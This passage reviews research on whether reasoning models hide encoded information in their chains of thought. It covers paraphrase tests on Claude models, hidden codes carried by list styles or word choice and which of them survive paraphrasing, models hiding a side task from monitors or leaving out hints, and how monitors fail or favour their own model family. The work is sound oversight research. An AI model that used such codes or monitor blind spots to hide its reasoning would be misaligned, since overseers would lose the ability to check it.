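Roger's main experiment avoids this by never making a model read a paraphrase of what it has just written. Roger collected 10,000 traces in which an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved a math problem correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Roger then fine-tuned two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, one on the original traces and the other on the paraphrases. Each copy then answered the same 1,500 MATH questions, writing its own reasoning from start to finish.

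Their accuracy was almost the same. Roger later put five times the difference at about 7 points, so the difference was about 1.4 points. If the checkpoint had needed a code that paraphrasing destroyed, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done noticeably worse.

This result is informative because the students needed to reason to solve the problems. Without a chain of thought, their accuracy was more than 50 points lower. Roger also trained a student to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gave it many extra passes through its layers but no useful text. With a weaker base model, called L, counting was no better than answering immediately. So the students relied on the content of the traces, and the paraphrases preserved nearly all of the content they needed.

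Roger also tried to damage a possible code more crudely, by deleting words at random before training L on the traces. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. Roger calls this result ambiguous because missing words also make ordinary reasoning harder to imitate. A more informative result is that the deletions did about as much harm to paraphrased traces as to original ones. If the originals had contained a fragile code that L could learn, the deletions should have harmed them more.

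Two variations gave similar results. Students built on four weaker base models were far less accurate than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet students, but they did about as well with paraphrases as with originals. When Roger had the traces paraphrased in separate chunks, with a slightly different prompt, accuracy was a little lower. This could be because paraphrasing in chunks removed more of any code, but these paraphrases were also less consistent in style, and Roger hadn't filtered out those that were much longer or shorter than the original, as he had in the main experiment.

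The paraphrases were not especially good. In one trace, the checkpoint correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" and checks the calculation again. The paraphraser changed this to "This is wrong", although the calculation was right. The student trained on such paraphrases picked up the phrase and used it repeatedly while solving the same problem. Accuracy hardly fell despite such changes, which is further reason to think that the original wording contributed little to accuracy.

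### How much a small gap rules out

A small gap doesn't mean that the code's contribution was equally small, because the paraphraser may have removed only part of it. Suppose paraphrasing removes a share *b* of whatever the code contributes, and accuracy falls by *g* points. The code then contributed

*g* / *b* points.

Roger would be very surprised if the paraphraser had broken less than 20% of the link between the layout or wording and the reasoning. If it broke at least 20% (*b* = 0.2), the gap of 1.4 points (*g* = 1.4) means that the code contributed at most 7 points, compared with more than 50 from the chain of thought as a whole. A gap of 5 points in a future model would raise the limit to 25, about half of the benefit of reasoning, which Roger says would be very concerning.

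The limit of 7 points is uncertain. Roger puts the standard error of each accuracy at about one point. If the errors were independent, the true gap could be around 4 points, and the same calculation would give a limit of about 20. The students answered the same questions, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller. The calculation also assumes that a code loses value in proportion to the damage, but a code that stored every running total in two places could lose a fifth of its marks and still work perfectly.

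A code can also survive a paraphraser that changes every mark. If the paraphraser turned all bulleted lists into numbered ones and all numbered lists into bulleted ones, the code would only be reversed, and the student could learn the reversed version. Roger agrees with this objection in principle. To guard against it, he instructed the paraphraser to standardise the text and sampled the paraphrases with some randomness. Either giving every list the same style or choosing each style by coin flip would destroy the list code. Nobody knows how close the actual paraphrases came to doing either.

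Another concern, raised by Anwar and colleagues, is that the student may never learn the code. If both students reason in plain words because 10,000 examples are too few to teach a code, they will do equally well whether or not the original model used one. When a reader later asked about this, Roger replied that the student trained on the original traces did nearly as well as the model that wrote them. If that model had depended on a code the student couldn't learn, the student should have done much worse.

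So the test really needs three scores, one from the model that wrote the traces and one from each student.

| Pattern of accuracy | What could explain it |
|---|---|
| All three are similar | The students needed no code, or the code survived paraphrasing |
| Both students are much worse than the model that wrote the traces | The students couldn't learn a code, or couldn't learn to reason well in plain words |
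| Only the student trained on paraphrases is much worse | Paraphrasing removed a code, lost real steps, or made the text harder to learn from |

Roger's reply seems convincing as an argument against a code the original model needs, but it leaves open a code the model uses without needing it. A student model could learn to do the encoded step in words, or within its layers, and reach the same accuracy. Roger mentions a related possibility, that encoded reasoning helps a model learn during reinforcement learning but isn't needed to imitate the result. For most safety purposes, a code the model doesn't need for mathematics matters less than an essential one, though it would show that the model can encode its reasoning.

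The experiment does count against the view that reasoning models would soon develop a lot of hidden reasoning because English is an inefficient way to think. Roger chose mathematics because reasoning helps there more than almost anywhere else and because developers do so much reinforcement learning on it. However, all the traces came from runs with a fairly large thinking budget. A model that had to keep its reasoning short would have more to gain from encoding information in the layout of the text, and Roger agrees that this case would be worth testing.

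### Later Claude models

Anthropic has since run this test on new models, starting a section on "ruling out encoded content" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and repeating the test for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For the Opus 4.6 test, Anthropic took 11,000 mathematics transcripts from reinforcement learning, all without tool use, and cut the user-facing answers down to the final result. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased the reasoning, using a new prompt that made it copy large chunks of the original less often than Roger's paraphraser had.

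The two retrained models performed very similarly on the 2025 AIME competition. Anthropic concluded that information lost in the paraphrase hadn't meaningfully contributed to performance, and that people can therefore likely understand most of what the model uses from its mathematical reasoning.

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and each model attempted every problem 16 times. Even if each model's 480 attempts were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4 to 6 points between two equally good models, depending on their accuracy. So this test might have missed a gap that Roger would find very concerning. A larger set of problems would help more than further attempts at the same 30.

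The traces came from a checkpoint before the final one because the test takes a lot of resources. Most of the reinforcement learning was over by then, and Anthropic expects encoded reasoning to emerge gradually if it emerges at all. That expectation is reasonable, but Schulz and colleagues saw one model learn a hidden code quite suddenly, so a late checkpoint is safer than an early one.

Anthropic ran the test on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with 9,000 transcripts, the same paraphraser and an internal mathematics benchmark. The two retrained versions again scored about the same.

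The cards for two later releases have no section under this heading. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports tests of how well a model controls its reasoning text and how useful that text is to a monitor, and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test of control. If Anthropic has stopped running the paraphrase test, it would be worth bringing back. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon, and paraphrasing it in plain words could help show whether the jargon matters.

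All of these tests used one Claude model to paraphrase another. A reader suggested to Roger that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share a code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and preserve it when paraphrasing. Roger would be very surprised by this, but would like to see results with other paraphrasers. Claude 3.5 Haiku wasn't used because it was very hard to get it to paraphrase long texts. The concern is slightly stronger for Opus 4.6, since Anthropic started its reasoning training from the traces of earlier Claude models, mainly Opus 4.5. Using a paraphraser from another company would be an easy way to check.

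### What a paraphraser leaves in place

Anwar and colleagues tested how much hidden information paraphrasing removes, using their loan task, in which a model summarises an application and the summary secretly records the applicant's nationality. They trained a model to write and read each of several codes, paraphrased 1,000 summaries per code, and checked whether the model could still reach the right decision. They used a mild paraphraser, which had Roger's prompt adapted to non-mathematical text, and an aggressive one, which was told to change formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure to disrupt any hidden message.

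The table shows how often the model made the right decision for the codes that depend on layout or wording. A model that relied only on the code would score about 50% if the code were removed.

| What carried the code | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered lists or dashes | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100% | 84% | 38% |
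| Active or passive voice | 100% | 50% | 52% |

The mild paraphraser destroyed only the code based on active and passive voice. It left the list code almost untouched, although Anthropic's own example of how a model might encode reasoning is the choice between bulleted and numbered lists. We therefore can't assume that a paraphraser removes list styles. The result doesn't show that Anthropic's tests would have missed such a code, because the adapted prompt told the paraphraser to preserve structure, a Qwen model did the paraphrasing, and Anthropic has changed its own prompt since Roger's experiment.

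The 38% accuracy for "employment" and "job" is well below 50%, so the paraphrased word must still carry information about the right decision, but in reverse. Reversing all of the model's decisions would give 62% accuracy. The aggressive paraphraser probably replaced each word with the other fairly often, which is a partial version of the swap that could let a student learn a reversed code.

Codes carried by higher-level patterns in the content can survive standard paraphrase, because a faithful paraphraser keeps the content.

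The aggressive paraphraser removed more but also distorted the content more often. A language model compared 100 pairs of texts for each code and judged that the mild paraphraser had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. The aggressive paraphraser changed $11,457 to "more than $11,000" and 12 years to a decade and a half. In one summary, it labeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the number, making them 12 times too high.

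These errors affected decisions even when the summaries contained no code. After the aggressive rewriting, a model trained on ordinary summaries correctly rejected 59% of the applications it should have rejected, down from 67%, and correctly accepted 74% of those it should have accepted, up from 71%. Vague wording had probably hidden some of the high expenses that were reasons to reject. In a paraphrase test, a fall like this could be mistaken for the loss of a code.

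Anwar and colleagues conclude that the paraphrase test is a poor way to evaluate encoded reasoning, because either result has an innocent and a worrying explanation. That conclusion seems too strong. They trained models directly to use simple codes, and they acknowledge that codes arising from reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to damage. Mathematical reasoning also leaves less freedom over content than a loan summary does. They tested whether the model that knew a code could still read it after paraphrasing, but not whether a new student trained on the paraphrases would learn what was left of it.

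A null result from one paraphraser is weak evidence. It would be stronger if the researchers first planted a few known codes in similar traces and showed that their paraphraser removed them, because they could then say which codes the result covers. They could check removal with the steganographic gap, which should fall to about zero when a paraphraser removes a code. For the list code, Anwar and colleagues measured a gap of 34 points before paraphrasing, 29 after the mild version and 8 after the aggressive one.

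The measure is also imperfect, because a strongly negative gap can mean that the code has disappeared. For the code based on active and passive voice, both paraphrasers pushed the gap below −20 points. The model that could decode the text had learned to rely on the code, so it did worse than the Sentinel once the code was gone.

### Testing without retraining

Retraining a large model for every test is expensive. Liu and colleagues propose a *paraphrasability* score that needs only one paraphrase of a trace and the probabilities the model assigns. If the model gives its answer with probability p₁ after the original trace and p₂ after the paraphrase, the score is

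(log p₂ − log p₁) / −(log p₁ + log p₂).

The formula has the same form as their necessity score, but with the sign reversed. A score of zero means the rewording made no difference, and a score near −1 means the answer became very unlikely.

The score can exaggerate small changes when the model starts out nearly certain. A fall from 99% to 90% scores −0.83, while a fall from 50% to 5% scores only −0.62, even though the model loses far more of its ability to answer in the second case. Many traces end with the answer, so probabilities near 100% are probably common. Anyone using the score should also report the two probabilities.

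Liu and colleagues tested it on versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, that they had trained to reason in a code. The tasks were to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate with as few swaps as possible, to calculate dates, and to find the largest island in a grid. They chose these tasks because another small model solved fewer than 20% of the problems without a chain of thought and more than 90% with one. For each task, they trained the encoded model on 5,000 traces in which they had used a fixed codebook to replace the numbers and important words.

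GPT-4o mini then paraphrased the model's traces. As expected, the encoded model's scores moved away from those of a version trained on ordinary traces, and paraphrasing with Gemini 2.0 Flash gave similar results. The comparison is a useful control because the ordinary model was also given text it hadn't written. The control is incomplete, though, because paraphrasing may disrupt a model that reasons in an unusual format more than it disrupts other models. Liu and colleagues mention this kind of problem.

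The signal was clearest early in training and weakened later, especially on the island task. Liu and colleagues think this may be partly because it was hard to train the model to use the code without losing accuracy. A score near zero at the end of training is less reassuring than scores near zero throughout. The score takes little enough compute that developers can calculate it at many checkpoints, which they couldn't easily do with Roger's method.

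This was an easier case than a disguised code because the codebook changed the words that carry the reasoning, so almost any rewording would interfere with it. The prompts also gave the model the codebook. A code based on list styles might survive a paraphraser that changed every sentence but kept the layout, and the score would then stay near zero.

### Teaching a paraphraser to translate

A paraphraser can close the steganographic gap by making the text less useful to the Receiver or more useful to the Sentinel. If it destroys a code, the model can no longer use that code, but people reading the trace still won't know what it contained. A monitor could read the hidden steps if the paraphraser instead translated the code into plain words.

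Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model as a translator to rewrite traces from their coin-flip model that used four code words. They rewarded the translator for reducing the gap between that model and the one that had learned only "heads" and "tails", and penalised it if the Receiver's answer changed. Making the text useless to both the Receiver and the Sentinel would have lowered its reward, so it had to help the Sentinel.

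The gap almost disappeared because the Sentinel gained much more from the rewritten traces than from the originals, while the traces remained as useful to the Receiver. A second paraphraser, trained only to keep the answers correct and unchanged, didn't have this effect. So ordinary paraphrasing doesn't necessarily make a code readable, even when it preserves everything the Receiver needs.

This supports only limited conclusions, because code words in a coin puzzle are very easy to spot and the puzzle has only two possible states. A paraphraser might also earn the reward by solving the problem itself and writing the answer, so researchers would have to check that it had translated the steps. Training it also requires a Receiver suspected of using a code, a Sentinel that can't read the code, and a task on which the code helps, because the paraphraser learns from the measurable gap between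 the Receiver's performance and the Sentinel's.

### Paraphrasing while the model works

To work as a defence, a paraphraser has to reword each piece of text before the model builds on it, so it can interrupt a code only between pieces. If the model stores a running total in one list and uses it in another list in the same paragraph, it has already used the total by the time the paraphraser sees it. Shorter pieces would leave less room for this, but they would also interrupt ordinary reasoning more often. Roger suggests paraphrasing one large paragraph at a time, because a single equation on its own line gives the paraphraser almost nothing to reword.

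Errors are a more serious problem here than in a test. Suppose a trace has ten paragraphs, and a paraphraser damages each one at the same rate as the loan summaries. If the errors are independent, the mild paraphraser would damage at least one paragraph in about 26% of traces, and the aggressive one in about 83%. Some of these errors would be harmless, and a good model might notice and correct others. But a mathematical argument can depend on one number, and if the paraphraser changed it, no written copy of the original would remain.

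Developers might get much of the benefit from simpler changes. A short program could give every list the same style, capitalise all headings the same way, and remove unusual spacing without changing any words or numbers. This would destroy the list code, but it wouldn't affect vocabulary or sentence structure, which would still take a language model to change.

Models might also adapt to paraphrasing. One reader of Roger's work suggested training a model to solve problems while a paraphraser rewrites its reasoning, to see whether the loss of accuracy goes away. If it did, paraphrasing would be a more practical defence. But reinforcement learning would also reward any hidden code that survived the paraphrasing. Most models struggle to learn such a code even with help, so this is probably not an immediate danger, but developers would have to keep testing for it.

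Anwar and colleagues describe a related method by West and others, *tandem training*, in which a weaker model sometimes takes over and writes part of a stronger model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. The stronger model has to write reasoning that the weaker one can continue. It loses some accuracy as a result, but still does better than the weaker model. Unlike paraphrasing, this gives the model a direct incentive to be readable.

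Neither method makes a model mention something it leaves out of its reasoning. In the same system card as the paraphrase test on Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a test in which the model has to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 26% of cases, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. Paraphrasing the traces that omit the side task would only reword what the model wrote about its main task.

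### What a surviving fingerprint proves

Classifiers can still identify which model wrote most paraphrased answers. Paraphrasing that leaves enough to tell Claude from GPT might also leave enough for a code, but the classifier result alone doesn't show that paraphrasing is a weak defence.

Reasoning text might carry a code that survives paraphrasing, but a surviving fingerprint isn't evidence that it does. A code would have to vary with the intermediate results, and the model would have to use it. If a model always gives more background than other models, a faithful paraphrase will keep that background. The habit identifies the model without recording anything about the problem.

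The fingerprint survives paraphrasing, so paraphrasing does not reduce every model's text to the same neutral prose. Part of what remains may be the places where a model interrupts itself to check its work. In the cosecant example, the paraphraser changed the wording of the interruption but not its position. To find out whether the positions of these checks also record something about the problem, one would have to move or remove some of them.

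If paraphrasing removed the fingerprint, that wouldn't prove it had also removed a code. All the models might share the code, or it might be in a part of the text that the classifier doesn't use. Paraphrasing might also leave the fingerprint but remove other signals, such as subliminal ones that depend on the exact choice of tokens.

The two measurements are more useful together. Someone could repeat Roger's experiment with traces from several open models and train a classifier to identify which model wrote the original of each paraphrased trace. If the classifier fell to chance while the students stayed as accurate as before, that would show the students didn't need the habits that had identified the models. If the classifier still did well, the students' unchanged accuracy would show only that they didn't need the habits the paraphraser had removed.

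## What follows for detecting hidden messages and monitoring one model with another?

A detector that looks for unusual text can easily raise false alarms, because one model's ordinary style can look just like another model's encoded messages. Monitors that look for content handle unfamiliar styles better, but their accuracy varies a lot between tasks and between the models they monitor. A model's text is probably more familiar to a monitor from the same family, but that monitor may also share some of the model's blind spots and be slightly biased towards its text. These family effects seem small compared with the differences between individual monitors. Developers should therefore focus more on testing a monitor on traces from the model it will check than on which family it comes from.

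### What does innocent text look like?

*Steganalysis* is the search for hidden messages in text or images that look innocent. The classical method checks whether a suspicious example deviates from the known statistics of innocent ones. Anwar and colleagues see two problems with applying this method to reasoning traces. First, collecting innocent traces requires already knowing which traces contain hidden messages. Second, normal reasoning varies so much between models and training methods that a reference collected from one model may not suit another.

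An invented example shows how badly a borrowed reference can fail. Model A writes 20 lists in each trace and, out of habit, numbers 10% of them and bullets the rest. Someone builds a detector from A's traces that flags any trace with six or more numbered lists. This detector works well for model A. If the lists are independent, it flags only 1.1% of A's traces that contain no hidden message. If A adopted the even-or-odd code, about half of its lists would be numbered, and the detector would flag 98% of its traces.

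Model B numbers 20% of its lists, also out of habit, and the same detector flags 20% of B's innocent traces. Model C numbers half of its lists, and the detector flags 98% of its innocent traces. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because the lists in C's innocent traces look just like those in A's coded traces. If C adopted the code, it would still number about half of its lists, so even someone who knew C's habits perfectly couldn't detect the code by counting numbered lists.

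Hidden messages are presumably rare, which makes false alarms more of a problem. Suppose 10 traces in 100,000 contain the code. With model A, the detector would find all or nearly all of those 10 but also raise about 1,100 false alarms, so about one alarm in 115 would be real. With model B, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real.

Comparing a model with its own past traces removes the fixed differences between models. If B goes from numbering 20% of its lists to numbering half of them, something has changed. But if B was already using a code when someone collected the reference traces, the detector will treat the code as normal. Traces from early in training are less likely to contain a code, but they also differ from later ones for reasons unrelated to a code. For example, o3 used the word "watchers" more often as its training went on. A new prompt template or a different mix of tasks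 could also change a model's style.

A tester could instead compare two groups of traces from the same model. For example, they could sort C's traces by whether the first running total is even or odd, then check whether the first list is numbered more often in one group. C's general preference for numbered lists would affect both groups equally, so this could detect a code that counting lists would miss. However, the tester has to guess which fact the model might be recording and which feature of the text records it. A difference between the groups also wouldn't prove that the model uses the information.

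A language model asked whether a trace looks suspicious still depends on a reference, which is its own standard for normal text. If a code is perfectly secure, meaning that coded text has exactly the same distribution as innocent text, no method that examines only the text can find it. The steganographic gap can still reveal such a code, as Anwar and colleagues point out, and measuring the gap doesn't require a sample of innocent traces.

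### Content in an unfamiliar style

Most monitors look for content, such as a plan to cheat on a test, rather than hidden messages, and they can find it in any style they understand. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on traces from new models. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, also called OwlSight, as a monitor. It reads a trace along with a description of what to look for, such as whether an authority's opinion pushed the monitored model towards answer B.

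The researchers tried it on traces from Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, neither of which had written any of its training examples. They compared it with two general-purpose models prompted to do the same job. To score a monitor, they multiplied the share of real cases it flagged by the share of innocent cases it left alone, then by 100. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 81, one that decides by coin flip scores 25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The table shows the results when the description was specific.

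| Model that wrote the traces | Target | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | OwlSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | Reasoning process | 40.75 | 40.14 | 62.90 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Use of a given skill | 17.67 | 17.37 | 82.10 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Sycophancy | 4.75 | 77.82 | 86.10 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Instruction following | 29.39 | 19.04 | 38.10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Reasoning process | 35.76 | 48.83 | 64.10 |
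| GLM-5.3-Flash | Use of a given skill | 22.00 | 22.02 | 76.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Sycophancy | 20.71 | 82.67 | 75.50 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Instruction following | 35.83 | 19.57 | 15.40 |

OwlSight did best in six of the eight rows. On the main benchmark, where most traces came from a limited set of models, it scored 78.45 for sycophancy and 75.89 for skill use, and it did about as well on the new models. For instruction following, it scored 38.78 on the main benchmark and almost the same on Kimi's traces, but only 15.40 on GLM's.

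The two general-purpose models scored 4.75 and 77.82 for sycophancy on the same Kimi traces. None of the three monitors comes from the Kimi or GLM family, so this spread can't be a same-family advantage. The low score also doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Luna couldn't interpret Kimi's reasoning. Yan and colleagues used one flagging threshold per monitor for every model and target. A monitor that interpreted every trace correctly would still score 5 if its threshold were so high that it flagged only 5% of the real cases and none of the innocent ones. Choosing a new threshold for each model's traces might therefore remove some of the spread. OwlSight also had an advantage unrelated to style, because it had learned the researchers' definition of each target in training.

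Yan and colleagues also had the traces rewritten to weaken the cues a monitor would look for while keeping the meaning. OwlSight's average score across 11 kinds of behaviour fell from 69.57 to 63.47 with specific descriptions, and from 66.80 to 56.35 with general ones. OwlSight must therefore get most of its information from the meaning of the text, although wording helps when the description is vague.

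### What different models leave out

A monitor also depends on how much the monitored model writes down. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint might say that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer or that a leaked answer key listed it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its trace acknowledged the hint's influence.

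The share of influential hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. If a trace doesn't mention the hint, that is fairly good evidence that the hint had no effect on the DeepSeek model, but much weaker evidence for Seed. Rates also differed between related models. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, 15 points less than the newer V3.2-Speciale, and two Qwen models differed by 12 points. A single model's rate can also vary widely between types of hint. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of influential hints overall but only 16.7% of those about an answer it had supposedly given earlier.

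The exact rates depend on how researchers measure them. With a second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other judges, Qwen3.5-27B rose from seventh place to first. Anthropic had earlier reported a rate of only 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and Young attributes the difference partly to the new hints being more explicit. But Seed came last with both of Young's methods, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates was at least 50 points with each. So a developer who finds that monitoring works well on one model can't assume it will work on another, even one from the same family.

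Monitors that read only the final answer miss more with some models than with others. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched traces and answers separately for words related to the hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a hint, these words appeared only in the trace. The figure was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Searching for words is crude, since "source" and "evaluation" counted as signs of certain hints but could easily appear for other reasons. Even so, reading only the answers would clearly miss far more with Step than with Qwen.

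### Judging whether an argument works

A monitor can notice that a trace mentions a professor more easily than it can check a derivation. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write step-by-step solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists and language models identified the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Eight monitors judged whether each of the 237 solutions contained an error.

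Yeadon and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions a monitor flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitors' scores ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.844 for Claude Fable 5, and on average they identified the right step in only 26% of the flawed solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had detected Kimi's sycophancy well, but here it flagged 94.5% of all solutions, sound or not, so a monitor that is good at one task can be nearly useless at another.

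Telling the monitors the correct answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but this mostly helped them check the conclusion. They caught many more of the solutions with wrong answers, but slightly fewer of the 24 with a correct answer and an error along the way, though that drop could easily be due to chance. Only two of those errors undermined the main argument, so missing the others would often be harmless. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that invalid reasoning behind correct answers is common even in school mathematics, especially on harder problems.

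Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. In 55% of the cases where a monitor had previously found the exact error, it now passed the solution.

### Do models recognise their own text?

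Whether a model treats its own text differently matters for choosing a monitor. Models are bad at identifying which texts they wrote. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write short essays, stories and explanations, then asked each model to choose the author of every text from a list of the ten. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as the 10% expected by chance. For the longer texts, of about 500 words, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their guesses, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. When explaining their guesses, they often associated those two families with high quality.

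This is far worse than the classifiers, which can be nearly perfect on similar text. The text contains the information needed to identify its source, but the models didn't use it when asked. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes models' ability to recognise their own text as contested, since other studies have found that some models do so more often than chance.

A model can also react to its own text without being able to identify itself as the author. G. and Lindsey (*From Simulation to Enaction*, 2026) had five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured how uncertain each model was about the next token. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. A base version of Llama didn't show the effect, so it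 seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

None of these experiments used reasoning traces, which are longer and may be easier to recognise. But the results suggest that asking a monitor whether it wrote a trace is a bad way to check whether authorship affects its judgement.

### Does a monitor favour its own family?

Favouritism is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four model families compare pairs of answers from those families, with no judge seeing its own answers. Comparing each judge's ratings of its own family with its ratings of the others would have made Qwen seem to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi not at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were stronger and Yi's weaker. They therefore compared how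 different judges rated the same family's answers.

On this measure, judges from all four families favoured their own family's text, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. A familiar style may explain much of this preference. Each token of same-family text was about twice as predictable to the judge, and controlling for predictability reduced the effect by 61%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that style can influence a monitor even when the content is equally good.

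Rewriting every trace in a neutral style might reduce that influence, but it could also remove useful content. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* warns that a provider's summary may leave out the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor needs to judge how confident the model was. The summary could also make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

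Earlier studies probably overstated how much models favour their own answers. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer just because it is unsure. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. But on one set of open-ended tasks, a Gemma model was still 23 percentage points more likely to choose its own inferior answers than similar ones from other models.

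The results also vary by judge and task. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, judges showed no strong tendency to rate their own families more leniently. *CAREBench* is the more relevant kind of test for safety monitoring, because a monitor usually has to decide whether one trace is acceptable rather than choose the better of two.

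Whether a model rates an output in a new conversation or in the one that produced it can matter more than the model's family. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code or take other actions and then rate them. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, it separated correct from incorrect code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When it wrote and rated the code in the same reply, the AUC fell to 0.89. In one security test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction when they rated it as their own earlier output.

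Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if the code appeared in a new conversation, so developers can avoid most of the bias by giving the monitor a fresh context. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when the actions came from another model, so tests on other models' actions could make a self-monitoring model look more reliable than it is. Developers therefore need to test such a model on its own actions.

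### Same family or another family?

The usual argument for a monitor from another family is that it will make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how strongly models' errors were correlated on five sets of reasoning problems. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between models of the same family, and 0.47 between models of different families. The last two numbers are close, and on three of the five sets the same-family models had the lower correlation. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth

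*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Nine models from one family would be worth 1.7, and nine from different families would be worth 1.9.

Results from panels of judges are similar. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families provided only about two independent votes on language tasks, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found little improvement with 32. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) concludes that choosing models from different families doesn't reliably make their errors more diverse. However, two judges that differed only in their random training seed had more strongly correlated errors (0.36 to 0.39) than different models on average (0.24). The case for avoiding near-copies is therefore stronger than the case for avoiding a whole family.

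These studies mostly measure how models answer or judge questions, not how well they check reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that in *Chain-of-Models*, where they gave an auditor another model's trace and answer and asked it for its own answer. The prompts contained misleading cues, such as a claim that most people had chosen a wrong option. GPT-4o auditing Qwen2.5-72B did better than a same-family pair on three of four kinds of cue. But in the same-family pair, Qwen2.5-72B audited the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The two pairs therefore used traces from different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of family.

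The differences between auditors from other families are more informative. Answering alone, Kimi-K2.5 resisted the claim about what most people had chosen and got 87.5% of the questions right. After reading Qwen2.5-72B's trace, it got only 40% right, while GPT-4o got 88.7%. When the user stated a wrong opinion, GPT-4o did slightly worse than Qwen had done without an auditor, and GLM-5 did best. A strong model from another family can therefore be a poor monitor, and a developer can't predict this from its accuracy when it answers alone.

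Shared mistakes could still matter on hard problems. In the physics experiment, monitors often ignored errors when they judged the conclusion correct. A same-family monitor that would have reached the same wrong conclusion as the model it monitors might also overlook an error, although the experiment didn't test this.

A same-family monitor might also read traces better, but the evidence is weak. Models sometimes continue reasoning from their own family slightly better than reasoning from another. Sentinels related to a model trained in a cipher also missed less of its hidden information, though refusals may explain much of that difference. If a model did develop a code, a copy of it would be the most likely to understand it. But if the model was deliberately hiding something, the copy might also withhold it.

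*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) points to a way to use the copy's knowledge without relying on its judgement. It defines an ideal monitor as one that has the original model's probability of producing each possible output after a given trace, and then has those outputs checked for the problem in question. A developer with access to the original model could approximate this by having it continue from the same trace many times and having a model from another family check the continuations. If the trace contained a hidden plan that the original model could use, the plan might show up in the continuations even if the checker couldn't read it in the trace. This would take much more compute than reading the trace once, and it would fail if the original model behaved differently when it detected the test.
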